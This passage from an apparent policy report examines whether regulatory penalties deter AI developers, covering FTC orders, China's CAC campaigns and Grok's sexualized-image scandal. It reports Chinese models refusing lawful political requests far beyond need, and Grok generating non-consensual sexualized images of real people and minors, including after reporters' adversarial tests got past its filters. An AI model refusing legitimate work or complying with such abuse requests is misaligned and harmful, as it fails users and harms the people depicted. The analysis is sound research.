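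Paravision's consent contracts are firmer evidence, though only of specific deterrence. The case that comes closest to showing an effect on another company involves Clarifai, which makes face recognition software. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave Clarifai about three million user photos without telling the users. OkCupid and its parent, Match Group, settled with the FTC in late March 2026, and on 7 April Clarifai certified to the FTC that it had deleted the photos and the models it had trained on them. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* reported that the FTC had not accused Clarifai of wrongdoing and that the settlement carried no fine.

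This was a real change at a company that was not the target, but it is weak evidence of general deterrence. Clarifai acted after a settlement about its own data and reported directly to the FTC, which suggests that someone had asked it to. The deletion also came about twelve years after the transfer, and face recognition had improved so much by then that the models may have had little commercial value left. A developer that expects to replace its models every year or so has less to fear from an order that takes this long, unless the order also covers later models built with help from the old ones. The phrase "in whole or in part" could arguably cover those models, but nobody has tested that reading.

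The behavior of the largest developers doesn't suggest much deterrence either. After the first deletion orders, they kept training on vast collections of text and images from the internet, and many lawsuits followed. But most of those lawsuits concern copyright, whereas the FTC's cases concerned broken promises and children's privacy. A developer that collected public web pages could reasonably think Everalbum's order had little relevance to its own work.

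Everalbum's app switched on face recognition automatically except in Texas, Illinois, Washington State and the European Union, all of which, Lee points out, had special legal protections for biometric data. Everalbum made these exceptions before the FTC had brought any case against it, so they seem to be a response to those laws. Later improvements in how companies handle face data may therefore not all be due to the FTC.

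Better evidence would come from companies that the FTC never pursued. If those companies began requiring proof of consent in their purchase contracts soon after the Everalbum order, or began recording which data went into each model, the case for general deterrence would be much stronger. It would be stronger still if the change was largest in areas that state and European laws did not already cover.

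### Operation AI Comply and the Rytr reversal

In September 2024 the FTC announced several cases together as Operation AI Comply. They concerned deceptive claims about AI and the use of AI to deceive, and generally did not depend on how companies had obtained training data. One target was DoNotPay, which had advertised its service as a "robot lawyer". A company that receives an order against unsupported claims can either test its product until it has evidence for them or stop making them. Dropping the claims is usually cheaper, so the order may improve the advertising without changing the product.

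The case against Rytr, a small company that sells an AI writing assistant, went further because it targeted a feature, a tool for generating reviews and testimonials. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the FTC alleged that some subscribers had produced tens of thousands of reviews, and that the tool's likely only use was to help create fake ones. Rytr agreed in December 2024 to stop offering any such service. Two commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented.

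On 22 December 2025, with Ferguson now chairman, the FTC cancelled the order with Rytr's consent. In its AI Action Plan that July, the White House had told the agency to review all its past orders and seek to change those that unduly burdened AI innovation. Inside Privacy reported that this was the first time the FTC had acted on the instruction.

The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* rests mainly on a legal argument about when a supplier is liable for a customer's deception. A supplier can be liable if it creates the deceptive material itself, if its product is inherently deceptive, or if it knows or should know that the customer will use the product to break the law. The FTC found that the complaint against Rytr established none of these. The tool could draft an honest review, and the complaint did not allege that anyone had published a false one. Ferguson had argued in his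 dissent that the same theory would make the makers of pencils and word processors liable.

The reversal shows that the case was legally vulnerable, but it does not show that the tool was harmless, since it is hard to see why an honest customer would need tens of thousands of reviews. The original complaint did not connect generating reviews to deceiving shoppers, a gap the FTC might have filled with more investigation.

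### Expectations after the reversal

A company weighing the risk of an FTC order now has to consider whether a later commission would keep the order in force. Suppose a company thought there was a 20% chance of an order that would cost it $10m over 20 years, an expected cost of $2m. If, because of the Rytr decision, it now thinks the chance is only 5% and that an order would last four years on average and cost $2m, the expected cost falls to $100,000. The company might then launch a product that it would previously have held back.

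These invented numbers apply best to cases like Rytr's, in which the FTC blames a toolmaker for what customers might do. Lee notes that all five commissioners supported every case in the September 2024 announcement except Rytr's. That split made its reversal much more predictable than most. In the reversal decision, the FTC also promised to keep acting against companies that deceive people about what their AI can do, and cited DoNotPay as an example. A company that exaggerates its product's abilities therefore had little reason to change its estimate.

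Political change is also less likely to undo a model deletion than a ban. Rytr can legally offer its review tool again, but Everalbum could not have recovered its destroyed models if a new commission had cancelled its order in 2025. A company that expects friendlier commissioners therefore has a strong reason to fight a deletion order and delay the outcome.

The FTC's later actions support the view that its priorities shifted and enforcement did not stop. In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalized orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay $930,000 in total over false claims about "Active Listening", a marketing service they sold as AI-powered. In late October it demanded information from Delta, Uber, Target and several other companies about using personal data to set individual prices and pay, according to Law360's *FTC Probes Delta, Uber, Others Over Data-Driven Pricing*.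 It had opened its inquiry into companion chatbots in 2025.

The agency's new priorities may even conflict with what state laws require of developers. In a policy statement proposed in mid-2026, the FTC warned that companies could be deceiving consumers if they alter a model's outputs to comply with laws in Colorado and other states (Law360, *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*). A developer that changes its model to avoid a state penalty could then risk a federal one. A cautious company might make only changes it can easily undo, or wait for a court to decide which regulator is right.

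## Chinese regulators' interventions

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, controls AI services before release and punishes companies afterward. Because a chatbot needs official clearance before the public can use it, a Chinese developer has less room to delay than an American one, which can challenge an FTC order in court or hope for friendlier commissioners. Only the CAC's punishments count as enforcement actions. If Chinese models behave differently mainly because of the clearance system, their behavior is poor evidence that publicized penalties work.

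### Clearance before release

China's Interim Measures on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. According to *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026), a company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilize people must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) before launch. It must also use lawful training data, screen out illegal content and retrain models to prevent it. The forbidden content includes anything that incites subversion or harms the nation's image, and services must uphold "core socialist values". The Carnegie Endowment, which Pan and Xu quote, reported that CAC teams audited models with a strong focus on their answers to politically sensitive questions.

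The Interim Measures added to earlier rules. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a guide by Han Kun lawyers 解, 任 and 周 (2026), begins with the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms and ends with the 2026 rules on humanlike chatbots. Since September 2025, AI-generated text, images, audio and video must also carry visible or embedded labels, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026).

Many companies get through the filing process. Pan and Xu cite CAC figures showing that 238 services completed it in 2024. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) reported that the city had over 200 registered models in January 2026, or 30% of the national total, which implies around 670 across the country. These figures don't include failed or withdrawn applications, so they can't show how demanding the assessment is.

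In the compliance inequality, a company that skips the filing risks losing its whole Chinese market (M), so the fine hardly matters. But that risk deters companies only if someone notices unregistered services. App stores help with this. In 2026 Huawei added a check of filing and labels to its store, according to the CAC statement in Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). The CAC later said that stores run by Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO and Vivo were also rechecking apps they already listed. A small developer may therefore comply because a store requires it, without having heard of any penalty.

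### What the campaign totals count

After AI products are released, the CAC relies heavily on periodic clean-up campaigns called Qinglang ("Clear and Bright"). The 2025 campaign against misuse of AI began on 30 April and was due to last three months. According to Wininger's *China Launches Special Campaign*, its first phase focused on labels, illegal applications and platforms' ability to detect violations. Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026) described a four-month successor that would also check whether large models had been registered and properly reviewed for safety.

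The CAC has published the following totals. The 2025 figures come from CGTN's *China tackles over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* (2025), and the February 2026 figures from TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI-generated content* (2026).

| Announcement | AI products, websites or apps dealt with | Items of content removed | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025, partway through that year's campaign | Over 3,500 | Over 960,000 | Over 3,700 closed |
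| February 2026, on unlabeled AI content | Not given | Over 543,000 | 13,421 penalized |
| July 2026, first stage of that year's campaign | Over 14,000 | Over 6 million | Over 26,000 dealt with |
| September 2026 | Over 2,400 | Over 5.6 million | Over 49,000 dealt with |

These numbers are hard to compare even with each other. The September totals for products and content are lower than the July totals, so they can't cover the whole campaign. They probably cover only its second stage, which focused on false information, impersonation and harm to minors.

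The product totals also sound harsher in English than in Chinese. MLex's *China removes 14,000 illegal AI products in nationwide cleanup* (2026) describes the products in the July total as "removed", but the Chinese verb, *chuzhi*, means only that the authorities dealt with them. That could include ordering a company to fix a product and leaving it on sale.

Shanghai may account for much of the 2025 total. Eight days before the national announcement, TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025) reported that the city had taken down about 2,700 AI agents and removed more than 820,000 posts. If the national figures included these and counted them in the same way, Shanghai accounted for about 77% of the products and 85% of the content. The national total would then mostly reflect how actively one local office policed the platforms it supervises.

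The reported number of products rose fourfold between June 2025 and July 2026. Developers may have broken the rules more often, inspectors may have looked harder, or there may have been more AI products to inspect. A fall in the share of inspected products with violations would suggest that the 2025 campaign deterred developers, but the CAC does not publish that share for AI products. The millions of deleted posts are also weak evidence about developers, because users wrote or uploaded many of them. The nine withdrawn open-source datasets in the July announcement relate more directly to how companies build models.

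Another Chinese campaign produced more useful statistics. *China tightens app-data governance, targets ad profiling in nationwide campaign* (MLex, August 2026) reported that authorities had reviewed over 20,000 apps and software components for privacy violations. They ordered fixes to more than 4,000 (roughly one in five), publicly named more than 1,100, and took the toughest measures, including removal, against more than 400 (roughly one in fifty). The review covered apps of every kind, not just AI apps, and the authorities may have picked suspicious ones, but repeating the same review each year could show whether compliance was improving.

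In its July statement, the CAC also reported that Alibaba had improved its keyword blocking, Zhipu had built a model to review conversations that turn harmful after an innocent start, and DeepSeek had added checks for malicious samples in its training data. It said MiniMax was detecting and blocking attempts to use its AI to write viruses and phishing software. If these accounts are accurate, the changes were at the fourth level (training data or model outputs), where European authorities have seldom obtained changes. But the statement gives no test results or dates for the changes, and a company has little reason to contradict the regulator that clears its products. Some of this work may have been routine maintenance that the CAC counted as a result of its campaign.

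Beijing's regulators told platforms to get better at detecting new variants of banned material. This suggests some users or developers had responded to earlier removals by changing the material just enough to avoid detection, as in Jin and colleagues' redesign model.

### Penalties against named companies

On 28 April 2026 the CAC announced penalties against the apps CapCut, Maoxiang and Dreamina AI for failing to label AI-generated content properly (TechNode, *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI-generated content*, 2026). ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, owns all three. The labeling rules had been in force for almost eight months, so the rules alone had not made one of China's largest technology companies comply.

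The penalties seem light. Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026) mentioned inquiries, orders to fix the problem, warnings and unspecified penalties for the individuals responsible. Eleven days earlier, China's market regulator had fined seven e-commerce platforms a total of 3.6 billion yuan over food safety, and their legal representatives another 19.7 million yuan, according to CMS's *China regulatory update*. The offenses and the regulators differ, so the comparison doesn't prove that AI companies get special treatment, but it does show that Chinese authorities can impose large fines on technology companies.

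By September, the CAC said that ByteDance's chatbot Doubao and its competitors at Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu had improved their compliance with the labeling rules. The three competitors may have been reacting to ByteDance's punishment, which would be general deterrence, or to direct demands from the CAC, which was pressing the whole industry during the same months. Sampling each chatbot's output for labels before and after 28 April could test this.

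One case offers a little evidence on whether public criticism keeps a company out of later trouble. OECD's *35 AI Chat Apps, Including Zhipu Qingyan and Kimi* (2025) reports that in May 2025 a Chinese cybersecurity center named 35 apps, including the chatbots Kimi and Zhipu Qingyan, for collecting personal data improperly. Kimi's developer, Moonshot, was in trouble over user data again in September 2026, when The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reported that the CAC was investigating whether Moonshot and DeepSeek had sent sensitive data to the American developer Anthropic.

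The investigation followed an Anthropic report accusing seven Chinese companies of passing customers' requests to its model Claude and harvesting the answers. *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026) reports that the CAC summoned all seven and questioned staff at Moonshot and DeepSeek. Zhipu, which developed the other chatbot named in 2025, was also among the seven. If Anthropic's allegations are true, the earlier criticism did not make either developer careful enough with customers' data. However, the 2025 complaint was about collecting too much data, and the new one is about where the data went, so the companies could have fixed the first problem and still caused the second.

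A summons is useful to a regulator because it is quick and needs no court, but it leaves outsiders little to examine. By 22 September the CAC had not decided on any penalty, and neither Moonshot nor DeepSeek had commented publicly. Anything the managers promised in those meetings may never become public, unlike OpenAI's correspondence with the Garante.

### Severe action and its effect on investment

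China's crackdown on technology companies, which began in 2020, is the main precedent for much harsher treatment. It included antitrust penalties against Alibaba and Tencent. Project Syndicate's *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI*, an interview with the law professor Angela Huyue Zhang, puts the cost to companies at more than $1 trillion in market value, far more than any fine in an AI case. Executives at today's AI companies have good reason to remember the crackdown, even if the CAC rarely does more than warn them.

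Zhang sees few benefits from the crackdown. She says it failed to attract new competitors, seems to have strengthened the dominant companies, and badly damaged investors' confidence. Other companies and their backers responded to the penalties partly by investing less, which is not the same as obeying the law more carefully. The pandemic and a property slump also hurt investment in those years, so the crackdown was probably not the only cause of the decline.

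### Tests of political refusals

The effect of Chinese regulation on models is easiest to study in their answers to political questions, because researchers can ask Chinese and foreign models the same questions. Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, drawn from censored social media events, human rights reports and blocked Wikipedia pages. They asked each model every question 100 times, in separate conversations.

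When asked in Chinese, the Chinese models refused far more often:

| Model | Share of questions refused |
|---|---|
| BaiChuan (2023) | 60% |
| DeepSeek (2025) | About 36% |
| Ernie Bot (2023) | 32% |
| ChatGLM (2023) | 10% |
| Five foreign models | 0% to 2.8% |

Between 8% and 22% of Chinese models' answers were also completely wrong, compared with 6% to 10% of foreign models' answers. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. Some of these errors could come from gaps in the models' training data, since censorship had already removed much political material from the Chinese internet on which they trained.

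Pan and Xu tested that explanation by asking the questions in English. All the models refused less often, but the language made much less difference than whether the model was Chinese or foreign. The gap between Chinese and foreign models also narrowed sharply on 30 less sensitive topics. Missing Chinese training data, weaker technology or customers' general preferences therefore can't easily explain the whole pattern.

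*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger set of controlled comparisons, using 72 requests for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity, such as organizing a petition. Each request had three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place, which differed only in the place names and the word for the government. Four Chinese models, Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi, refused 86.1% of the requests set in China, 24.0% of those set abroad and 28.5% of those set in the invented place. Kimi, for example, drew up a plan for a petition in a Canadian city but directed a user with the same request in China to official channels.

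The requests also varied in whether they involved organizing people and whether they supported the government:

| Refusals by the four Chinese models | Expressing an opinion | Organizing other people |
|---|---|---|
| In support of the government | 23.6% | 53.7% |
| Against the government | 41.7% | 65.7% |

The models refused requests to organize a rally or petition in favor of the government more often than requests to help criticize it. This fits earlier research on Chinese social media, which found that censors cared more about collective action than about criticism. A developer trying only to please customers would be unlikely to arrive at this pattern.

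American models showed a milder version of the same pattern, refusing 22.9% of the requests set in China and none of those set abroad. The CAC's filing rules can't easily explain these refusals, which may reflect concern for users' safety in China. Subtracting the American gap from the Chinese one leaves about 39 percentage points to be explained by factors particular to Chinese developers, including regulation, training data and their own choices.

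The figures above come from requests in English. The gap between requests set in China and those set abroad was 62 percentage points in English but about 20 in Chinese, partly because the models more often dodged requests in Chinese without openly refusing them. Such evasions made up 23% of political answers in Chinese and 2% in English. Counting only open refusals therefore underestimates how much help the models withhold from Chinese speakers.

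### Filing, fear of punishment or company choice

Both studies acknowledge that they cannot prove regulation caused the refusals, but the timing makes clean-up campaigns an unlikely main cause. The CAC credited its 2025 campaign with making BaiChuan adopt stricter standards for collecting data and with improving political filters at the company 360. But the BaiChuan model Pan and Xu tested dates from 2023 and already refused more questions than any other model in their study. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested DeepSeek on 646 sensitive topics in February and March 2025, also before the campaign. For some topics, DeepSeek's interface returned only the error message "Content Exists Risk".

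The filing system fits the timing better. Of the Chinese models in Pan and Xu's study, ChatGLM had the fewest refusals and was the only one released before the Interim Measures took effect. This is only suggestive, because it is one model and its academic origins may explain the difference. Stronger evidence would come from comparing versions of the same model from before and after its developer filed it with the CAC, or versions that the same company released in China and abroad.

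Fear of punishment could explain why the models refuse so broadly. Suppose, for illustration, that one forbidden answer carries a one-in-a-million chance of a suspension costing 100 million yuan, for an expected cost of 100 yuan. If refusing a harmless question costs the company 1 yuan in annoyed customers, it will accept almost 100 needless refusals to prevent one forbidden answer. The models do seem to refuse more than they need to. When Liu and colleagues asked them to sort requests in Chinese by whether they involved organizing people, three of the four correctly classified political criticism as mere opinion 95% of the time. Yet the four models refused 42% of requests to criticize the government without organizing anyone.

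Company choice is harder to separate from the other two explanations, because a company that expects an audit will choose cautious training data and filters. DeepSeek does not accept every regulator's demands. It let Italy's ban stand when the Garante objected to its handling of personal data, but it has much more to lose in China. The filing rules probably explain why Chinese developers built political filters, and the threat of suspension probably explains why the filters block so much. Both could have happened without a high-profile penalty against another AI company.

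### Strict on politics, lenient on growth

Observers disagree about how strict this system is. *HRIC Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026), by the advocacy group Human Rights in China, emphasizes that political requirements increasingly shape how companies design and run AI systems. The refusal studies support that view. Zhang, by contrast, argued in *Chinese Regulators Give AI Firms a Helping Hand* (2023) that the Interim Measures showed a government trying to strengthen its AI industry rather than hold it back. Her later article, *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), adds that the rules give the public little protection and serve partly to signal the state's support for AI.

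The two views are compatible if regulators care more about some violations than others. CEPA's *China Walks Perilous AI Tightrope* describes enforcement as lax until a company or its product challenges the Communist Party's control. The warnings to ByteDance fit this description, since missing labels mislead the public but seldom threaten the Party. However, a warning is not necessarily lenient. If a warning from a regulator that can suspend the service is enough to make ByteDance add the labels, a fine would not change ByteDance's behavior any further, though it might still deter other companies.

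Leniency may also be temporary. Zhang expects Chinese regulation to be relaxed at first, then suddenly strict, then relaxed again, according to The Decoder's *China's lax AI regulation is a strategic move to bolster domestic tech*. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) likewise describes a cycle between control and growth, which depends on how strong China believes its technology and economy are. A developer that accepts either account has reason to doubt that next year's penalties will be as mild as this year's.

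The larger campaign of 2026 and the September summonses could be the start of a strict phase, but more inspections and meetings are weak evidence of one. The outcome for DeepSeek and Moonshot, two of China's most successful AI developers, will be better evidence. The allegation concerns sensitive data leaving the country, so the state's interest in growth conflicts with its interest in control. If the CAC removes their apps or imposes a substantial fine, the strict phase Zhang describes has probably begun. A private order to fix the problem would fit her account of leniency, but outsiders might never learn what the companies had to change.

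## Grok's image generator before and after regulators stepped in

The evidence on Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is much better than for the Chinese cases because many of Grok's images were posted publicly. Users of the social network X, which xAI owned by then, could ask Grok's account there to alter someone's photograph and get the result as a public post. Researchers and journalists counted those posts before and after regulators stepped in. Grok also has a separate app and website, where outsiders can see an image only if someone shares it.

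### January 2026 day by day

xAI gave Grok on X an image-editing feature in December 2025, and users increasingly asked it to undress people in photographs. On 31 December Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, reported that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images over the next nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. On 6 January X's head of product wrote that a four-day surge in traffic had brought the highest engagement in the company's history. He did not mention the images, but if they drove much of that traffic, X had a commercial reason to leave the feature alone.

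The dates below come mainly from the authorities' announcements and a chronology in *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief by the European non-profit AI Forensics.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 January | French authorities opened an investigation |
| 5 January | Britain's Ofcom contacted X |
| 8 January | The European Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of the year |
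| 9 January | X limited image generation to paying subscribers |
| 11–12 January | Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok |
| 12 January | Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X |
| 14 January | California's attorney general opened an investigation into xAI, and X announced wider restrictions |
| 23 January | Malaysia lifted its block |
| 26 January | The European Commission opened a formal investigation into X |
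| 3 February | Britain's privacy regulator opened an investigation into X and xAI |

X introduced the limit to paying users on the day of Ofcom's deadline for an explanation. (Conger and colleagues date the limit to 8 January, perhaps because of the time difference.) Of the formal investigations in the table, only the French one had begun by then, so the others can't have caused this first change. Private pressure from Ofcom, the victims' complaints and the press coverage could all have contributed to it.

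On 14 January, having already limited who could use the product, X restricted what it could produce. X said it would stop Grok's account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for paying subscribers. According to the statement quoted by DW, X would also block users from generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear, but only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal". TechSpot reported that these included Britain, where X said it was complying with a law against creating such images. That offense did not take effect until 6 February. X therefore attributed the British block to a law that was not yet in force, not to the investigation Ofcom had opened on 12 January.

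Blocking a service puts more immediate pressure on a company than investigating it does. Malaysia and Indonesia both blocked Grok (Ang, 2026, *Malaysia and Indonesia move to ban Musk’s Grok AI*). Malaysia's regulator also appointed lawyers to begin legal proceedings, according to The Sun Malaysia's *Malaysia lifts suspension on Musk’s Grok chatbot*. The news agency Bernama reported that the regulator restored access after twelve days because X had confirmed that the required security measures were in place. Indonesia restored access later, after X sent the responsible minister a letter describing its measures, which included stronger technical protection and limits on some features. VOI's *X Corp Agree to Comply with Indonesian Law* quotes an official who promised to test X's claims continuously and to block Grok again if violations continued.

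X announced its wider restrictions three days after Malaysia's order, so the blocks may have contributed to them. But the published terms are much vaguer than the nine conditions Italy set for ChatGPT. Malaysia ended its block based on X's assurances, and Indonesia left most of the checking until after it began restoring access.

India got assurances from X without imposing a block. After a warning from the IT ministry, X accepted its mistake and promised to obey Indian law, according to government sources cited in LexisNexis' *X ‘accepts its mistake’, assures it will comply with Indian laws* (2026). The sources said about 3,500 pieces of content had been blocked, far fewer than the millions of images Grok had posted worldwide.

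### How many images Grok produced

AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) provided the earliest large sample, more than 20,000 images not selected for their content. People in minimal attire appeared in 53% of them, and 81% of those people were women. A few days later, the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh examined everything Grok's account posted over 24 hours and counted about 6,700 images an hour that were sexually suggestive or undressed someone, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). TechSpot reported that the other leading websites for such images averaged 79 an hour combined.

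Conger and colleagues at *The New York Times* used one AI model to find images of women and another to judge whether the images were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. They also reported a count by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that studies online abuse.

| Who counted | Period | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 25 December–1 January | Over 20,000 images | 53% showed people in minimal attire |
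| CCDH | 29 December–8 January | Random sample of 20,000 images | 65% were sexualized images of men, women or children |
| Conger and colleagues | 1–7 January | 525,000 images | At least 41% were sexualized images of women |
| Oh | 5–6 January | All images posted in 24 hours | About 6,700 sexualized images an hour |

The percentages differ partly because CCDH counted anyone in swimwear or underwear, while Conger and colleagues counted only women and chose a cautious estimate. That estimate implies about 1.8 million of the 4.4 million images over nine days, or 8,300 an hour, which is reasonably close to Oh's figure. Because four separate counts agree on the scale, a flaw in one method is very unlikely to explain it.

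The number of images of children is less certain. CCDH found 101 sexualized images of children in its sample and estimated a total of more than 23,000. Because the sample contained so few, sampling error alone means the total could be anywhere from roughly 18,000 to 28,000. AI Forensics found that 2% of its images showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger, but it used a Google model to estimate their ages, and not all of these people were in minimal attire.

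None of these counts could show whether the people pictured had consented, and some users may have asked for pictures of themselves. However, AI Forensics found that 95% of the posts mentioning Grok's account were replies to other people's posts, so most users were probably not editing their own photographs.

### What changed on X

AI Forensics sampled Grok's public images again on 13 and 14 January. The share showing people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to less than 10%.

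The limit to paying users cannot easily explain that fall by itself. Before the limit, verified users, who were roughly the paying ones, generated 22% of the images. If they had carried on as before, the total would have dropped by 78%, but the share showing people in minimal attire would have changed only if paying users had different tastes from other users. Combining the drop in volume with the drop in share gives a rough estimate of the total effect. Of every 100 images before the limit, 53 showed people in minimal attire. Afterward there would be only 22 images, and at most two or three would show people in minimal attire, a fall of about 96%.

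Most of this drop came before X announced its wider restrictions late on 14 January. X may have tightened its filters a few days before telling anyone, as AI Forensics suspected. Users may also have lost interest after a sudden craze, or become more cautious as governments threatened prosecutions. The before-and-after comparison can't separate these causes, but a fall this large in two weeks would be surprising if X had done nothing.

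X was slower to remove the images Grok had already posted. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualized images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on X, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

The restrictions also continued to fail in some cases. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, collected two million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March and examined about 50,000 in which it had produced an image. A language model flagged 2,643 likely cases of abuse, and a human reviewer confirmed 1,526 in which a user had explicitly asked for a sexualized image of a real person and Grok had complied. That is 3.05% of the image conversations, or 2.94% excluding the 57 in which users said they were the person shown.

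The 10% and 3% figures are not comparable and do not show a further decline, because AI Forensics counted anyone in minimal attire, whereas Fontana and colleagues counted only explicit requests that Grok fulfilled. Fontana and colleagues have no comparable data from before the restrictions and say they cannot tell whether abuse rose or fell. Their study does show that such images kept appearing on X between five and ten weeks after the company announced a block.

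Fontana and colleagues also found that nine users accounted for 20% of the confirmed cases. X could probably have reduced the total substantially by suspending those users' accounts, at least until they opened new ones. Some of the remaining abuse therefore resulted from X's failure to act against repeat offenders, as well as from the limits of filtering technology.

### What continued on the app and website

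Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported that on 9 January people could still generate pictures in the standalone Grok app without subscribing. Conger and colleagues found that the restrictions of 14 January did not cover the app or the website either.

On 19 January AI Forensics examined 2,000 users' conversations with Grok. The overwhelming majority contained nudity or sexual activity, and some contained deepfakes of politicians or images of people who appeared to be minors. Outsiders can't see most private use, so these conversations don't establish what share of all Grok's images were sexual. But they show that the service could still produce material far more explicit than its public posts on X.

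*Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (Desmarais) reports that the next day Grok refused a journalist's request for a sexual image and said that xAI had blocked such content. This is weak evidence of an effective block, because it comes from a single request and a chatbot can be wrong about its own safeguards.

Nine reporters ran a more systematic test for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images*, published on 3 February. They gave Grok requests that described realistic cases of abuse, often with a warning that the person had not consented. According to a summary by the security company Malwarebytes, Grok produced sexualized images for 45 of 55 requests (82%) in the first round and 29 of 43 (67%) in the second, five days later. With so few requests, the drop could easily be due to chance, though it might reflect better safeguards.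 The reporters chose difficult cases, so the percentages do not show how often ordinary users obtained such images.

In June, an investigation by the magazine *Wired* still found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026).

The standalone service is the closest thing in this case to a comparison group for X, since the same company ran both and the same scandal affected both. One possible explanation for the contrast is that Ofcom and the European Commission had clear powers over X, where output fell, but not over the app. AI Forensics made a similar argument in January when it warned that pressure on X left harmful features available elsewhere. However, xAI had introduced a "Spicy Mode" for adult content on Grok's website in August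 2025 and left it there, rather than moving these features to escape regulation.

Visibility could explain the contrast equally well. Images on X appeared in public, often below the victim's own post, and journalists could count them. Private images embarrassed the company less, and adult content was one of the app's attractions. If Ofcom had held the same powers over both services, the contrast would be a better test of whether legal authority or publicity made xAI act.

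### Why Ofcom could not investigate the standalone service

The Online Safety Act mainly regulates search engines, sites that publish pornography, and services where users encounter each other's content. A chatbot falls outside the Act if people interact only with it, it does not search multiple websites or databases, and it can't generate pornography. Even when the Act covers a chatbot, it does not cover everything the chatbot produces.

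Ofcom (2026) explained on 3 February how the law applied to Grok. When Grok posted an image on X, other users could see it, so X had duties to assess the risk and remove illegal content. The duties concerning illegal content generally did not apply when the standalone app created the same image for one person. Ofcom could therefore investigate how X had handled illegal images, but not how the app had created them.

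Ofcom's one possible route was the rule that services publishing pornography must use effective age checks, and it was considering whether to investigate xAI under that rule. Enforcing it would help keep children from seeing the images but wouldn't protect the people whose photographs users had altered, because a company could comply by checking every user's age and still let adults create abusive pictures.

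Other laws can reach further. The British offense that began on 6 February covers people who create or request such images, even in private, though it targets the user. Britain's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), is investigating whether X and xAI used personal data lawfully and built safeguards against harmful images when developing and deploying Grok. Altering a photograph of an identifiable person can involve personal data even if no one publishes the result, so the ICO does not depend on public sharing as Ofcom does.

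### The investigations by December 2026

On 14 October, after X corrected the fault in its age checks, Ofcom stopped examining whether X had met its duties to protect children from harmful content. It made no findings on those duties and said it might return to them. The illegal-content part of the investigation stayed open, and nine months after the investigation began, Ofcom had not issued a provisional decision.

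Dropping the age-check issue let Ofcom concentrate on the more serious accusations. It also meant X could correct a fault after Ofcom discovered it, with no finding against the company so far. If companies come to expect this, they have less reason to look for faults themselves.

Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, opened its own case over X's age checks five weeks before Ofcom's update. *Investigation commenced into X under Online Safety Code* (Molloy, 2026) describes it as the regulator's first formal investigation under that code. X may not have extended its British fix to Ireland, or the two regulators may have been concerned about different faults. In November X also paused some uses of personal data for training at the request of Ireland's privacy regulator.

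The EU case concerns whether X properly assessed the risks before adding Grok's features to its platform. X may have had to submit a special risk assessment before launching them, according to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). Vergnolle (2026) reported in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that the case was still pending in December. She found that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok, and that one had classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

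Vergnolle argues that Grok on X is either part of the platform or a related system, so X had to include it in its reports. If the Commission agrees, other platforms would have to assess their built-in chatbots. She also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. If xAI has enlarged the team since January, that would be good evidence of change at the fifth level (testing, staffing and release decisions), but its announcements about the episode don't show whether it has.

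California is investigating xAI itself, so its inquiry isn't limited to what appeared on X. Neither California nor the ICO appears to have announced a result. The EU's December ban on AI that generates non-consensual sexual content gives European authorities a more direct rule to apply to the app. Vergnolle doubts that new rules will help much if authorities don't enforce the existing ones.

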